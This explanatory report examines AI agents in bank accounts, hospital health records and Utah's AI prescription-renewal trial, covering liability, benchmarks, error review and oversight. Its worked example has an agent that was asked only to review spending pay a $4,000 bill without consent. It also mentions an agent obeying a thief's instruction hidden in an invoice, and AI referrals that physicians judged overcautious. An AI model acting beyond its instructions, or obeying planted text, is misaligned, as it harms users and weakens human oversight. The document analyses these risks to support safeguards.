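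David Sacks, the White House AI czar, objected to how Axios described the agents. He said most appeared to be acting with their users' permission and that this was "in no way" a cyberattack, even if it violated a bank's terms. He thinks banks should support such agents but could limit them to read-only access if they wanted. He called full write access with a user's credentials "a different risk category" that needs care.

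Sacks is right to distinguish a customer's own agent from a thief's, especially when deciding whether a crime has occurred. But a customer's agent can still send money to the wrong person, so the bank can't judge from her permission how much damage a mistake could do. Sacks and the banks disagree less about that risk than their statements suggest, since JPMorgan and Citi already allow the read-only access he describes.

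### Whether the banks are also protecting their deposits

Blocking agents also helps banks keep deposits. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could automatically move household cash from checking accounts, which pay about 0.1 per cent, into alternatives paying 3.3 to 5 per cent. Few people move their spare cash every week and bring it back before the rent is due, but an agent could. National Law Review cites one estimate that such transfers could cost banks $47 billion a year.

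The banks are also building competing tools. JPMorgan is developing Smart Cash, which will sweep customers' spare money, and Schwab has launched an assistant called Charley. With read-only access, an outside agent can tell a customer that she could earn more elsewhere, but she has to move the money herself. Many customers will not bother, so the restriction helps banks keep deposits even if security is the main reason for it.

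The security argument still holds, whatever the bank earns from the account. A payment is harder to reverse than a balance check. The bank can test its own assistant, fix the model version and keep the logs, but it can't do any of this for an agent on a customer's phone. The OCC's framework puts a bank's own autonomous payment agent in its highest risk tier, so it would be odd for the bank to be less careful with an agent it has never tested.

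The banks have not justified refusing payments by every outside agent indefinitely. JPMorgan has given no timeline for direct access. It could publish the tests, spending limits and records it would require, then apply them to both Smart Cash and Muse. If an outside agent met those conditions and JPMorgan still refused it, the competition objection would be much stronger.

### When a spending review becomes a $4,000 payment

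Suppose a customer gives an AI agent her banking password and types, "Review my spending and tell me where I could save." The agent finds a $4,000 roofing bill that looks unpaid and pays it. She had already paid the roofer by cheque, and he has since gone out of business. She asks her bank for the money back.

In the US, her claim against the bank depends on Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. If the transfer was unauthorized and she reports it promptly, the bank must bear most or all of the loss. The regulation defines an unauthorized transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and from which the consumer receives no benefit.

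Her agent had no authority to pay anyone if she asked only for a review. She also received no benefit, because she had already paid the bill. The bank could say that she had benefited if she had still owed the money, since the payment would have cleared her debt, or if the agent had moved the $4,000 to her own savings account at another bank.

It is harder to say who initiated the transfer. The regulation defines a person as a natural person or an organization, according to the legal database Lexaris, and software is neither. The bank could argue that the customer made the payment herself, using the agent as a tool. She could reply that the company running the agent made it. That reply may satisfy the definition, but it leads to a bigger problem.

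The definition excludes a transfer by a person to whom the consumer gave the "access device", unless she has told the bank that transfers by that person are no longer authorized. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) describes an access device as a card, code or other means of access that she can use to make transfers. Her password fits this description. If the company running the agent counts as the person that made the payment, it is also the person she gave the password to.

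The customer's one remaining good argument is that she never granted authority to make transfers of any size. The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, says that a consumer is fully liable if she furnishes an access device "and grants authority to make transfers" to someone who then exceeds that authority, such as a family member or co-worker. She can therefore argue that the comment does not cover her. The bank will answer that under the regulation itself, it matters only whether she handed over the password.

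The bank probably has the better argument because the regulation makes no exception for a password given for a limited purpose. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (Goodwin, 2026) also treats the question as largely settled in the bank's favour. But *New Reg E Liability* (Lande, 2026) warns that AI agents could greatly increase banks' liability under the same rules. Financial-services lawyers in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (Hill, 2026) expect agents to test the limits of consumer law and lead to litigation.

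The transfer would instead be unauthorized if a thief had tricked her into entering her password in a fake version of the agent, because the CFPB's comments cover access devices obtained by fraud. The case is harder if a genuine agent obeys a thief's instruction hidden in an invoice, because the thief caused the payment but never had her password, which she willingly gave to the agent's provider.

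### How much the bank's terms can change

Banks have been rewriting their contracts to put the risk on the customer. Under terms that took effect on 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo may treat requests made through a third-party AI tool as if they came directly from the customer (*We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*). Under JPMorgan terms that take effect on 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorizes everything it does. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that Ally Bank and Citi have also warned customers about agents' mistakes.

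These terms cannot remove a protection that federal law gives her. According to National Law Review's summary, the CFPB said in 2021 that banks may not rely on agreements that waive certain Regulation E protections, and that a customer's negligence does not increase her liability. So the contract should not shield the bank from liability if a court decides that the roofing payment was unauthorized, and the bank hardly needs the contract if the exclusion for shared passwords applies.

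A customer could protect herself against later payments by telling the bank that the agent is no longer authorized. If the agent connects through a permissioned interface, the bank could then cancel the agent's token. If the agent logs in with her password, there is no separate access to cancel, so the bank would have to change her login details and probably disconnect her devices too.

A read-only token could also improve her legal position. She could not use it to make transfers, so it probably would not count as an access device. If a weakness in the bank's interface let the agent make the payment anyway, the bank would find it much harder to rely on the exclusion.

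The method of payment also matters, because state law generally governs wire transfers. Goodwin explains that a wire can bind the customer even if it was unauthorized, provided the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith. Whether the federal law also covers online wires is now in dispute. *BofA Ruling Opens Door To EFTA Online Wire Fraud Claims* (Dryhurst and Mezzino, 2026) describes a customer who lost $106,000 after a caller took control of his phone. Bank of America denied his claim because it treated the transfers as wires outside the federal law, but the court's ruling could let victims of online wire fraud sue under that law.

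### The evidence that would decide the dispute

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act requires the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorized, whereas Lee Castleton had the burden of proof when the Post Office sued him over Horizon's figures. But a customer who says her AI agent made the transfer admits that she shared her password, which gives the bank most of the proof it needs. The rule therefore favors dishonest customers, because if she kept quiet about the agent and blamed a thief, the bank's log would contain only an ordinary login and the bank might have to refund her.

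The customer's dispute with the bank depends mainly on how the agent got access to her account, whether she had told the bank to stop the agent, and whether she benefited from the payment. Those facts are the same whether or not anyone can explain why the agent paid the roofer.

Her instructions matter much more if she makes a claim against the agent's maker. Goodwin says the law does not settle such disputes and that the result depends on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Her message asked for advice. If the maker's log shows that message, a payment and no request for her consent, she can show that the agent exceeded its instructions even if she does not know why it did. If she had written, "Review my spending and deal with anything overdue," the maker would have a reasonable defence.

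She may have trouble getting these records. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. The agent's maker, which she is suing, has the rest of the evidence. It should give her a record of her instructions, every action the agent took and every consent request as soon as she complains.

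The agent may also have written out its reasoning before it paid. A line such as "this bill is overdue, so I will pay it" would help show that the customer did not make the payment herself, but it would be weaker evidence of what caused the error. Tracing the cause would be most useful for showing that the agent's maker knew of the fault and failed to fix it.

Some disputes would remain even with perfect records. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every condition the user set but leaves her one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. Everyone can see what she asked for and what the agent did, but they disagree about whether she should have had to say she needed enough time to make the connection.

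Payment networks are starting to require better records for card purchases. Visa requires companies that offer payments by AI agents to register with it, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match that instruction and keep details of each transaction. Goodwin advises makers of agents to specify the amounts and types of transaction an agent may make, and to have the agent pause for confirmation when a payment is unusual. A $4,000 payment during a spending review would clearly call for confirmation.

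### Where the open-banking rules stand

Federal rules could give customers a safer alternative to sharing passwords, but none are in force. In October 2024 the CFPB issued a data-access rule under Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. The rule required banks to provide account data to customers and their authorized third parties through an interface built for software. It prohibited banks from charging for this access and aimed to end the collection of data with customers' passwords.

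Bank trade groups sued the same day, and a federal court in Kentucky later blocked enforcement. The largest banks' compliance deadline of 1 April 2026 passed without effect. The CFPB began reconsidering the rule in August 2025 and sent a new proposal to the White House for review a year later. By early November 2026 it had not published a final rule.

Fees are the main dispute. The CFPB is moving to lift the ban on charging third parties for data, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026). *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) reports that experts expect either banks or financial-technology companies to sue, depending on the fee structure. Banks can reasonably argue that a secure interface costs money to run. But if they charge too much, an agent's maker has an incentive to keep asking customers for their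 passwords, which it can use for free.

The CFPB also has to decide who counts as a consumer's authorized representative. If companies that run AI agents count, the customer in the example could let an agent review her spending without giving it the power to make payments. The 2024 rule covered access to data, so even if revived, it would not by itself require her bank to let an agent pay the roofer.

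## AI agents in the electronic health record

AI agents in hospitals often work through the screens built for staff. The electronic health record is the hospital's system of record and holds patients' charts, messages and orders. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released agents for this work, based on its models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna. According to OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026), they click, type and move between applications, so they can use record systems and insurers' websites that have no suitable interface for software.

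In OpenAI's example, a clinician recommends an MRI scan. If the insurer has to authorize it first, someone at the hospital must find the evidence in the chart and enter it on the insurer's website. An agent could do this and also draft the order and the chart note.

### One MRI request, and where a person approves it

Suppose a patient writes to her doctor that her left knee still locks after eight weeks of physiotherapy, and the doctor tells an agent to prepare an MRI request. The agent's software takes a screenshot and sends it to the model. The model outputs an action, such as a click on the tab for past notes. The software carries out the click and takes another screenshot.

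After many such steps, the agent has read the message, the physiotherapist's notes, an old X-ray report and the list of the patient's implants. The implants matter because an MRI scanner's magnet can move or heat some metals. The agent then starts to write.

| Step | Access | Where human approval should sit | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message and chart | Read | When the hospital grants access | Misses an implant recorded years ago |
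| Draft the MRI order | Write, as a draft | The doctor signs the order | Names the right knee |
| Draft the note | Write, as a draft | The doctor signs the note | Records ten weeks of physiotherapy instead of eight |
| Fill in the insurance request | Write, in the insurer's system | A member of staff submits it | Repeats either error to the insurer |

OpenAI lets organizations configure approvals, restrict an agent's access and keep audit logs, so the hospital decides whether the agent stops before each signature. The safest place to block the agent from signing is the record system. If the hospital gives the agent its own account, which can prepare orders but not sign them, a mistaken click on "Sign" will do nothing. The hospital has less control over the insurer's website. If the hospital's only login there can submit requests, an agent using it can submit them too.

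Working through screens also makes errors harder to catch automatically. The bank's address agent put the new address in a labelled field, which ordinary software could compare with the customer's message, whereas a click gives only a position on a screen. The hospital can still check that the draft order names the same knee as the patient's message, but it would have to write a separate check for each fact that matters.

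### What OpenAI's 99 per cent means

OpenAI reports that physicians rated GPT-6 Astra's work clinically safe in 99 per cent of 325 tasks from the record's inbox, and very or extremely helpful in 93 per cent of 646 assessments. Physicians had designed the tasks as simulations (Pennic 2026, in *HLTH26*). In one, the agent had to read notes about a child's fracture and a log of the child's weight, then draft a message to the caregiver with ibuprofen doses and advice on cast care, and a separate note for the chart. It left the message unsent and the note unsigned.

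The 99 per cent figure therefore refers to drafts that a clinician would still have to accept. Some of those drafts may also have contained errors, because a physician can judge a flawed draft to be harmless. In a Stanford trial of AI-written hospital summaries, physicians found omissions in 25 per cent of the summaries they assessed and inaccuracies in 20 per cent, but thought 88 per cent had no potential for harm, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*.

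To the nearest whole number, 99 per cent of the 325 tasks were rated safe, so two, three or four were not. The rule of three applies only to tests with no failures, but an exact binomial calculation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate at each of these counts. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest rate that could plausibly have produced that count.

Tim Burdick, a family physician at Dartmouth Health in New Hampshire, gets roughly 500 messages a week, according to Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026). At that rate, fifty doctors at a hospital would get about 5,000 messages per working day.

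| Unsafe tasks out of 325 | Observed rate | 95 per cent interval | Unsafe drafts a day, out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 per cent | 0.07 to 2.2 per cent | 31 (4 to 110) |
| 3 | 0.9 per cent | 0.2 to 2.7 per cent | 46 (10 to 134) |
| 4 | 1.2 per cent | 0.3 to 3.1 per cent | 62 (17 to 156) |

At the observed rates, Burdick alone would get between three and six unsafe drafts a week. The real number could be lower, because many of his messages are presumably easier than the test's multi-step tasks, or higher, because real charts contain contradictions, duplicates and scanned faxes that a simulation may leave out. OpenAI ran the models at their maximum reasoning effort, so a hospital that chose a lower, cheaper setting would need to test it separately.

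The helpfulness ratings also need some caution, because a doctor's impression of an AI tool can be quite different from its measured effect. In the Stanford trial, more than 65 per cent of the physicians thought the AI summaries saved them time, and nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary. The measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes and was not statistically significant. The physicians may still have found the tool helpful because it made the work less tiring, as their average exhaustion score fell from 1.75 to 1.20.

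### A score of 94.3 per cent on insurance paperwork

OpenAI also reports a score of 94.3 per cent on *HealthAdminBench*, Suhana Bedi, Ryan Welch and their Stanford colleagues' test of administrative work. Administration costs the United States more than $1 trillion a year, or almost 25 cents of every dollar it spends on health care, according to Stanford Medicine's *The $1 Trillion Problem AI Still Can't Yet Solve* (2026). The researchers built a simulated health record, two insurers' websites and a fax system. Experts wrote 135 tasks in three groups: getting an insurer's approval in advance, dealing with refused claims, and ordering medical equipment for home use.

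The researchers divided these tasks into almost 1,700 checkable steps. It is unclear whether the 94.3 per cent score refers to tasks or steps, because 94.3 per cent of 135 tasks is not a whole number. OpenAI may have averaged several runs, in which case the agent failed about eight tasks per run. If OpenAI counted steps instead, the share of tasks completed could be much lower. Each task has about a dozen steps, so if errors were independent, the agent would complete only about half of the tasks without an error.

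The software around a model can also change its score greatly. Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard for the benchmark, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.8 per cent when given only screenshots and 51.9 per cent when given an accessibility tree, a structured description of the buttons and fields on a page. GPT-5.4 scored 5.9 per cent with screenshots alone, far below its result with OpenAI's own computer-use software. GPT-6 Astra is newer, and its higher score probably reflects real progress, but a hospital that connects it through different software may not get 94.3 per cent.

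### Reading a chart and acting on it

Stanford researchers tested AI agents on reading and changing health records in *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025). Physicians wrote 300 tasks for a simulated record of 100 patients. Half asked for information, such as a patient's latest magnesium level, and the rest required a change to the record, such as ordering magnesium if the level was low. For the ordering task, an agent had to find the right result, check that it was recent, compare it with the normal range, choose the dose and write a valid order.

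| Model | Reading tasks completed | Acting tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 85 per cent | 54 per cent |
| GPT-4o | 72 per cent | 56 per cent |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53 per cent | 71 per cent |

Claude had the best overall score, but that average was misleading because it did much better at reading than at acting. A hospital that tested it only on reading would have expected far too much of it when it placed orders. Gemini did better at acting than at reading, so a hospital can't assume that a model that acts well also reads well. These models are now old, and their scores matter mainly as a reason to test reading and acting separately.

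A newer test from HealthRex, a Stanford research group, is closer to the MRI request. Its tasks are based on written consultations with specialists and require an agent to retrieve data from the record, reason about the case, place appropriate orders and document its plan. In one published session, Claude Opus 4.6 passed two of six checkpoints on a case of possible adrenal insufficiency, a shortage of essential hormones. A single session is weak evidence of how often the model fails, but it illustrates how an agent may do only part of the work, a failure that a reading test cannot reveal. A doctor who sees a reasonable order may assume that the agent also checked everything else.

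OpenAI has also tested reading. According to its *ChatGPT connects health records and healthcare sources*, physicians gave 4,363 ratings to answers based on connected records, across 27 uses such as medication reviews and summaries for the next shift. That is almost seven times the 646 assessments of its agents' inbox work, although mistakes in acting usually do more damage than mistakes in reading. OpenAI also uses physicians' feedback to improve its models, and physicians who have not worked with the company might notice different faults.

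### Tests by other researchers

In September 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, reported that reminding 20 models about safety reduced the share of harmful choices from 16.6 to 10.1 per cent. Hospitals should probably include such a reminder in a model's instructions, but it cannot replace permissions and checks outside the model, because about a tenth of choices were still harmful.

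The Mount Sinai researchers also looked at groups of ten runs and found that all ten answers fell into the same category in 80.4 per cent of the groups. A hospital that tries each test case only once can therefore approve an agent that would have made a different choice on the next attempt.

These results are compatible with OpenAI's 99 per cent figure. The Mount Sinai figures cover 20 models of varying quality, while OpenAI tested its newest model on a different kind of task. A hospital needs repeated tests of the agents it might buy, all on the same set of cases, with raters whom none of the developers chose.

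At Dartmouth, Burdick and the computer scientist Sarah Preum trained six models on more than 146,000 anonymized conversations between patients and clinicians, then had the models draft replies. The drafts were often more empathetic than the clinicians' messages, but they introduced errors. They also tended to offer a diagnosis immediately, where a clinician would have asked when pain began or how bad it was. Some participating physicians said they did not want to use AI.

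A similar tendency could affect the MRI request. A doctor who reads that a knee "still locks" might ask whether it gets stuck or is just painful to bend, because the answer could change whether a scan is worthwhile. An agent that moves straight to a solution might draft the order without asking. The draft would contain no false statements, so a reviewer looking only for factual mistakes would approve it. The models in the Dartmouth study, which included Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were about a year old when Connecticut Public reported the results, and newer ones may ask more questions.

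### How well clinicians catch errors

OpenAI's test stopped at unsigned drafts, so safety depends on what clinicians do with them. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians a simulated inbox with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained deliberate errors. On average the physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one physician dealt with all four. The physicians sent between 35 and 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited.

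If the fifty doctors in the earlier example missed unsafe drafts at that rate, about 30 of the 46 in the middle row would reach patients or charts each day. The true number could be much lower, because doctors know their own patients and a dangerous error may be easier to spot than the ones in the study. It could also be higher, because errors in real drafts may be much rarer than in the experiment, and a doctor who has approved 99 good drafts has little reason to expect a problem in the next one.

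Workload makes careful checking harder. If Burdick spent two minutes checking each of 500 drafts a week against the chart, it would take him almost 17 hours. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* reports that at Columbia University's medical centre in New York, replies were 29.5 per cent faster when clinicians used AI drafts, but average response times rose by 8.6 per cent after the centre introduced the tool. The researchers thought this was partly because clinicians had to review and possibly correct the drafts. A hospital that buys an agent to save time may press its doctors to spend less time on review, but an unsigned draft is safer than a finished action only because a doctor reviews it.

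Omissions are the hardest errors to find because the doctor has to know what should have been there. The omissions in the Stanford summaries were mostly plans for stable chronic conditions, doubts about a diagnosis, or the proper emphasis on a detail. The physicians noticed these omissions, and the researchers concluded that none changed immediate decisions. This is encouraging, but these were hospital doctors writing up their own patients, and they rated only 100 of the 1,274 summaries. The error counts also include only the errors they noticed. A doctor covering for a colleague would be much less likely to notice that a summary had left out an implant.

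Hospitals can measure how well their doctors review drafts by putting known errors into drafts on a training copy of the record and counting how many the doctors catch. They could also show the relevant sentence from the chart next to each claim in a draft, so that doctors can check a detail like "left knee" at a glance. The Stanford tool did something similar by adding citations to its summaries. A fixed checklist would work better for omissions. If the MRI form requires an entry for implants and ordinary software fills it from the implant list, the model can't leave it out.

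### How an error in the chart persists

Suppose a patient sends a message about her left knee, but the agent writes "right knee" in the order and the note, and the doctor signs both. The insurer authorizes a scan of the right knee. The radiologist's report repeats the reason for the scan from the order and describes the right knee as normal. A month later, another doctor opens the chart and finds the right knee in a note, an order, an authorization and a report. All four come from one mistake, though they look like independent sources, and the patient's message is still in the inbox, several screens away.

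Copying is normal in medical records. Wang, Khanna and Najafi (2017) analysed hospital notes in *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* and found that clinicians had typed only 18 per cent of the text. They had copied 46 per cent, and the software had imported the remaining 36 per cent. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (2022), Steinkamp and colleagues found that half of the text in more than 100 million notes from one health system duplicated earlier text about the same patient.

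Clinicians copy text for good reasons, since a patient's history does not change every day and retyping it would introduce new mistakes. But the copy usually does not show where the text came from. A sentence that an agent wrote and a doctor approved after ten seconds looks the same as one the doctor wrote after examining the patient. Once the doctor signs the note, the record attributes every sentence to her, much as Horizon attributed some of the Fujitsu engineers' insertions to sub-postmasters.

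A bank is more likely to find an old mistake because it can compare its ledger with the balances at other banks, and the totals should agree. A patient's chart has no total to check, so a mistaken "right knee" can stay there for years if nobody rereads the original message or asks the patient.

Another AI agent may then read the chart and build on the error. In an earlier Mount Sinai study, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave six models 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test that does not exist. On average, the models repeated the detail or elaborated on it in 66 per cent of cases. A warning in the instructions reduced this to 44 per cent. Newer models may do better with a fictitious test, which they can recognize as unfamiliar, but they would have more trouble with "right knee", because it is plausible.

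An omission can persist too, and it leaves no wrong sentence for anyone to notice or correct. If one summary leaves out an implant and the next agent starts from that summary, the implant will be missing from the account doctors read, even though the original entry still exists.

Correcting the chart does not always remove the error. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a patient can ask a hospital to amend a record, and the hospital normally has 60 days to respond. It can correct an entry by attaching the amendment or linking to it, so the wrong text may remain where an AI agent can read it. The hospital must also make reasonable efforts to inform others who have the wrong information and might rely on it, such as an insurer.

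The hospital could do this much more reliably if the record kept the origin of each AI-written sentence: the model version, the source in the chart, the original draft and the person who approved it. Staff could then search for every later note that had copied the sentence. As with the Dalmellington cash deliveries, they could correct this patient's record without knowing why the model wrote "right".

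### When the software counts as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. Congress made several exceptions in 2016. One covers administrative support, so software that only fills in insurance requests is not a device. Another covers some software that makes recommendations to clinicians. The FDA explains this exception in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026.

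The software must meet four conditions to qualify. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as the contents of a chart, and its recommendations must be for a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Small changes to the MRI agent could therefore change its legal status. It could qualify for the exception if it reads the radiologist's written report on an old X-ray and suggests a scan to the doctor, but it fails the first condition if it interprets the X-ray itself. The ibuprofen instructions in OpenAI's test are a draft for a clinician to review, but an agent that sent its own dosing advice straight to the child's caregiver would fail the third condition. An agent that signed the order itself would be hard to fit into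 the exception because it would be acting, not recommending. Prescribing without a doctor, as in Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, raises the same difficulty.

The fourth condition comes closest to requiring an explanation, but it does not require the cause of each output to be traced. The FDA is more concerned with whether the professional can see the patient data and medical reasoning that support a recommendation, and understand the software's limits. For the MRI request, the agent could show the patient's message, the physiotherapist's notes and the clinical guideline that recommends a scan. The doctor can judge whether these justify the order, even if the model's stated reasons differ from what produced its output.

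This is a sensible standard for a recommendation, which can be right or wrong whatever its origin. But it depends on doctors being able to review the basis for the recommendation, and the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment missed most of the errors in drafts they were able to review. A software maker could meet the standard with a well-designed screen that few doctors have time to read. The FDA will usually not have checked software used under this exception before it reaches a hospital, so the hospital should measure how often its doctors catch errors.

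### How errors get reported

Device status also affects who has to report an error. The maker of a medical device must generally tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days, but they do not have to report malfunctions that harmed nobody.

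These duties do not apply to software outside the device rules. If such an agent orders a scan of the wrong knee, the hospital may record the error internally or report it in confidence to a patient safety organization, a body that collects such reports under a 2005 federal law. In 2026, ECRI, a non-profit that investigates hazards in medical technology, also introduced a scheme for reporting AI errors. Doctors will probably leave most of the errors they catch unreported, since they can change "right" to "left" before signing and move on to the many other messages they have to answer.

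Software could collect the errors that clinicians correct in AI drafts before signing them, without asking anyone to fill in a form. The record system could store each unsigned draft, compare it with the signed version and flag changes to a side of the body, a drug, a dose or a patient's name. Many edits will be stylistic, so a person would have to review a sample. Even a rough count would help the hospital notice if errors doubled after a model update.

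A hospital that finds one knee order in which an agent swapped left and right has little evidence to explain the error. If twenty hospitals report the same swap in the week after an update, the developer has a date, a model version and a set of inputs to compare, and other hospitals can start checking their knee orders immediately. Each report needs to include the model version, the agent's settings and the original draft, because a description such as "AI documentation error" would hide the pattern.

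## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing an AI system that may eventually renew prescriptions without a clinician's approval. The system belongs to Doctronic, a New York telehealth company, and patients use it to renew drugs they already take for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure. In August 2026, physicians still had to approve every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* had prematurely described the trial that January as working "without physician involvement".

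A 2024 law lets Utah suspend specific rules for a company for a limited time while the state collects data. In a contract with Doctronic signed in October 2025, the state's licensing division promises that for 12 months it will not treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). The waiver cannot suspend federal law, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

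### One renewal, from pill bottle to pharmacy

Suppose a woman in rural Utah has taken lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, for years and has no refills left. She opens an account with Doctronic, which tells her that she is dealing with AI and explains how to complain to the state. An outside service verifies her identity. She then photographs her pill bottle, and software reads the label and checks that the name on it is hers. The renewal costs $4.

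Doctronic next queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of the prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If there is a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician. Otherwise the AI asks the patient why she takes lisinopril, whether it works, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or the usual blood tests. It also asks about allergies and other medicines. The AI compares her answers with clinical guidelines, then either approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply or refers her to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

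In the trial's first phase, a physician reviews each approval before Doctronic sends it to the pharmacy. The prescription identifies the AI as its source, and the pharmacist can refer it back to a Doctronic physician. The patient's own doctor gets no alert, and Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, leaves it to patients to tell their doctors. The company sends its refill data to Surescripts, however.

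These steps check her identity and prescription against outside evidence, but much of the medical assessment depends on her answers. Suppose a hospital told her last week to stop taking lisinopril because her kidneys were getting worse, and she misunderstood. Surescripts still lists the prescription, she says she feels fine, and the AI approves the renewal.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that a record of filled prescriptions may omit laboratory results, blood pressure, new diagnoses and a doctor's decision to stop a drug. The office points out that many ordinary renewals also rely on limited information. Utah pharmacists, for example, can already give emergency refills based on the pharmacy's own records. But the office concedes that a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face, and that up-to-date information matters most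 for chronic diseases, which Doctronic's patients have.

The office decided against requiring access to a patient's full chart, to keep the service open to the about 22 per cent of Utah adults who have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic ask for access or offer a free telehealth appointment, and record why patients decline. A patient who declines both can still get a renewal based on her own answers and the Surescripts record.

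### The drugs on the list

The AI can renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and asthma inhalers. The list excludes controlled substances, because people may abuse them, and injectables, which Pavelle said the company left out for safety. It also excludes short courses of antibiotics and, according to the memorandum, drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

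That last exclusion is not applied strictly. The list includes the diabetes drug metformin, although kidney tests are relevant to it, according to the same memorandum. The list also originally included flecainide, one of the heart-rhythm drugs that increased deaths among heart-attack patients in a large trial. Flecainide had passed reviews by Doctronic and by Utah clinicians. The office proposed removing it in May 2026, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns. These critics could find the mistake by reading a public list, but they could not have inspected the AI model in the same way.

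The office also proposed new checks for riskier drugs. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and recent or planned surgery, and refer patients to a physician if they answered yes to any of these questions. Patients would also need current laboratory results and a physician's visit after about 90 days. If ordinary software enforced these rules, they would catch some dangerous renewals even if the model failed for reasons nobody could explain.

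### From full review to spot checks

| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5 to 10 per cent |

Under the agreement, physicians would review renewals for the first 250 patients in total, whereas Becker's and Medical Economics (2026) reported that they would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The agreement's test is much weaker, because 250 patients spread over 190 drugs is little more than one patient per drug. Common drugs would probably account for most of the requests, so the AI could finish phase 1 without renewing some of the others.

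The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase 2 but does not define the term, so the decision to let the AI act alone depends on officials' judgement. Doctronic must send them monthly reports of approvals, refusals, complaints and any harm it learns of, and the state can cancel the trial at any time.

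Reviewing a decision afterwards is more useful for a prescription renewal than for a wire transfer. If a physician finds the lisinopril mistake within a week, the patient can stop taking the drug with most of her 90-day supply unused. The same review would be too late for a patient on apixaban who had a serious bleed on the third day.

### What agreement with physicians measures

Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases, but its top diagnosis matched in only 81 per cent. The study was not independent, because Doctronic's two founders were among its authors. It also tested a different task from renewing prescriptions. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, while a renewal depends on whether an existing treatment is still suitable.

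TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare both report results from the trial's first five months. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and referred 28 to a physician. Physicians accepted about 66 of the 72 and wanted more information about the rest. A second physician reviewed those remaining cases and usually agreed with the AI, leaving about two renewals that neither physician accepted. Physicians considered about nine of the 28 referrals overcautious.

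This procedure favours the AI. The second physician saw only the cases that the first had doubted, so the second review could raise the agreement rate (it rose from 91 to 97 per cent) but not lower it. A second physician might have doubted some of the 66 renewals that the first accepted. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent evaluation. The state's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, describe physicians as agreeing with the AI as often as they agree with each other.

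Even perfect agreement would not show that the renewals were safe. In the lisinopril example, the reviewing physician reads the answers that the AI collected, sees nothing wrong and approves. This counts as a success in the trial, although the patient's kidneys may get worse. The American College of Physicians (2026) argued in a letter to the board that agreement rates alone do not establish safety, and asked for independent evidence on whether the system misses clinically important problems. It also warned that automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much, could make physicians agree with the AI more than they should.

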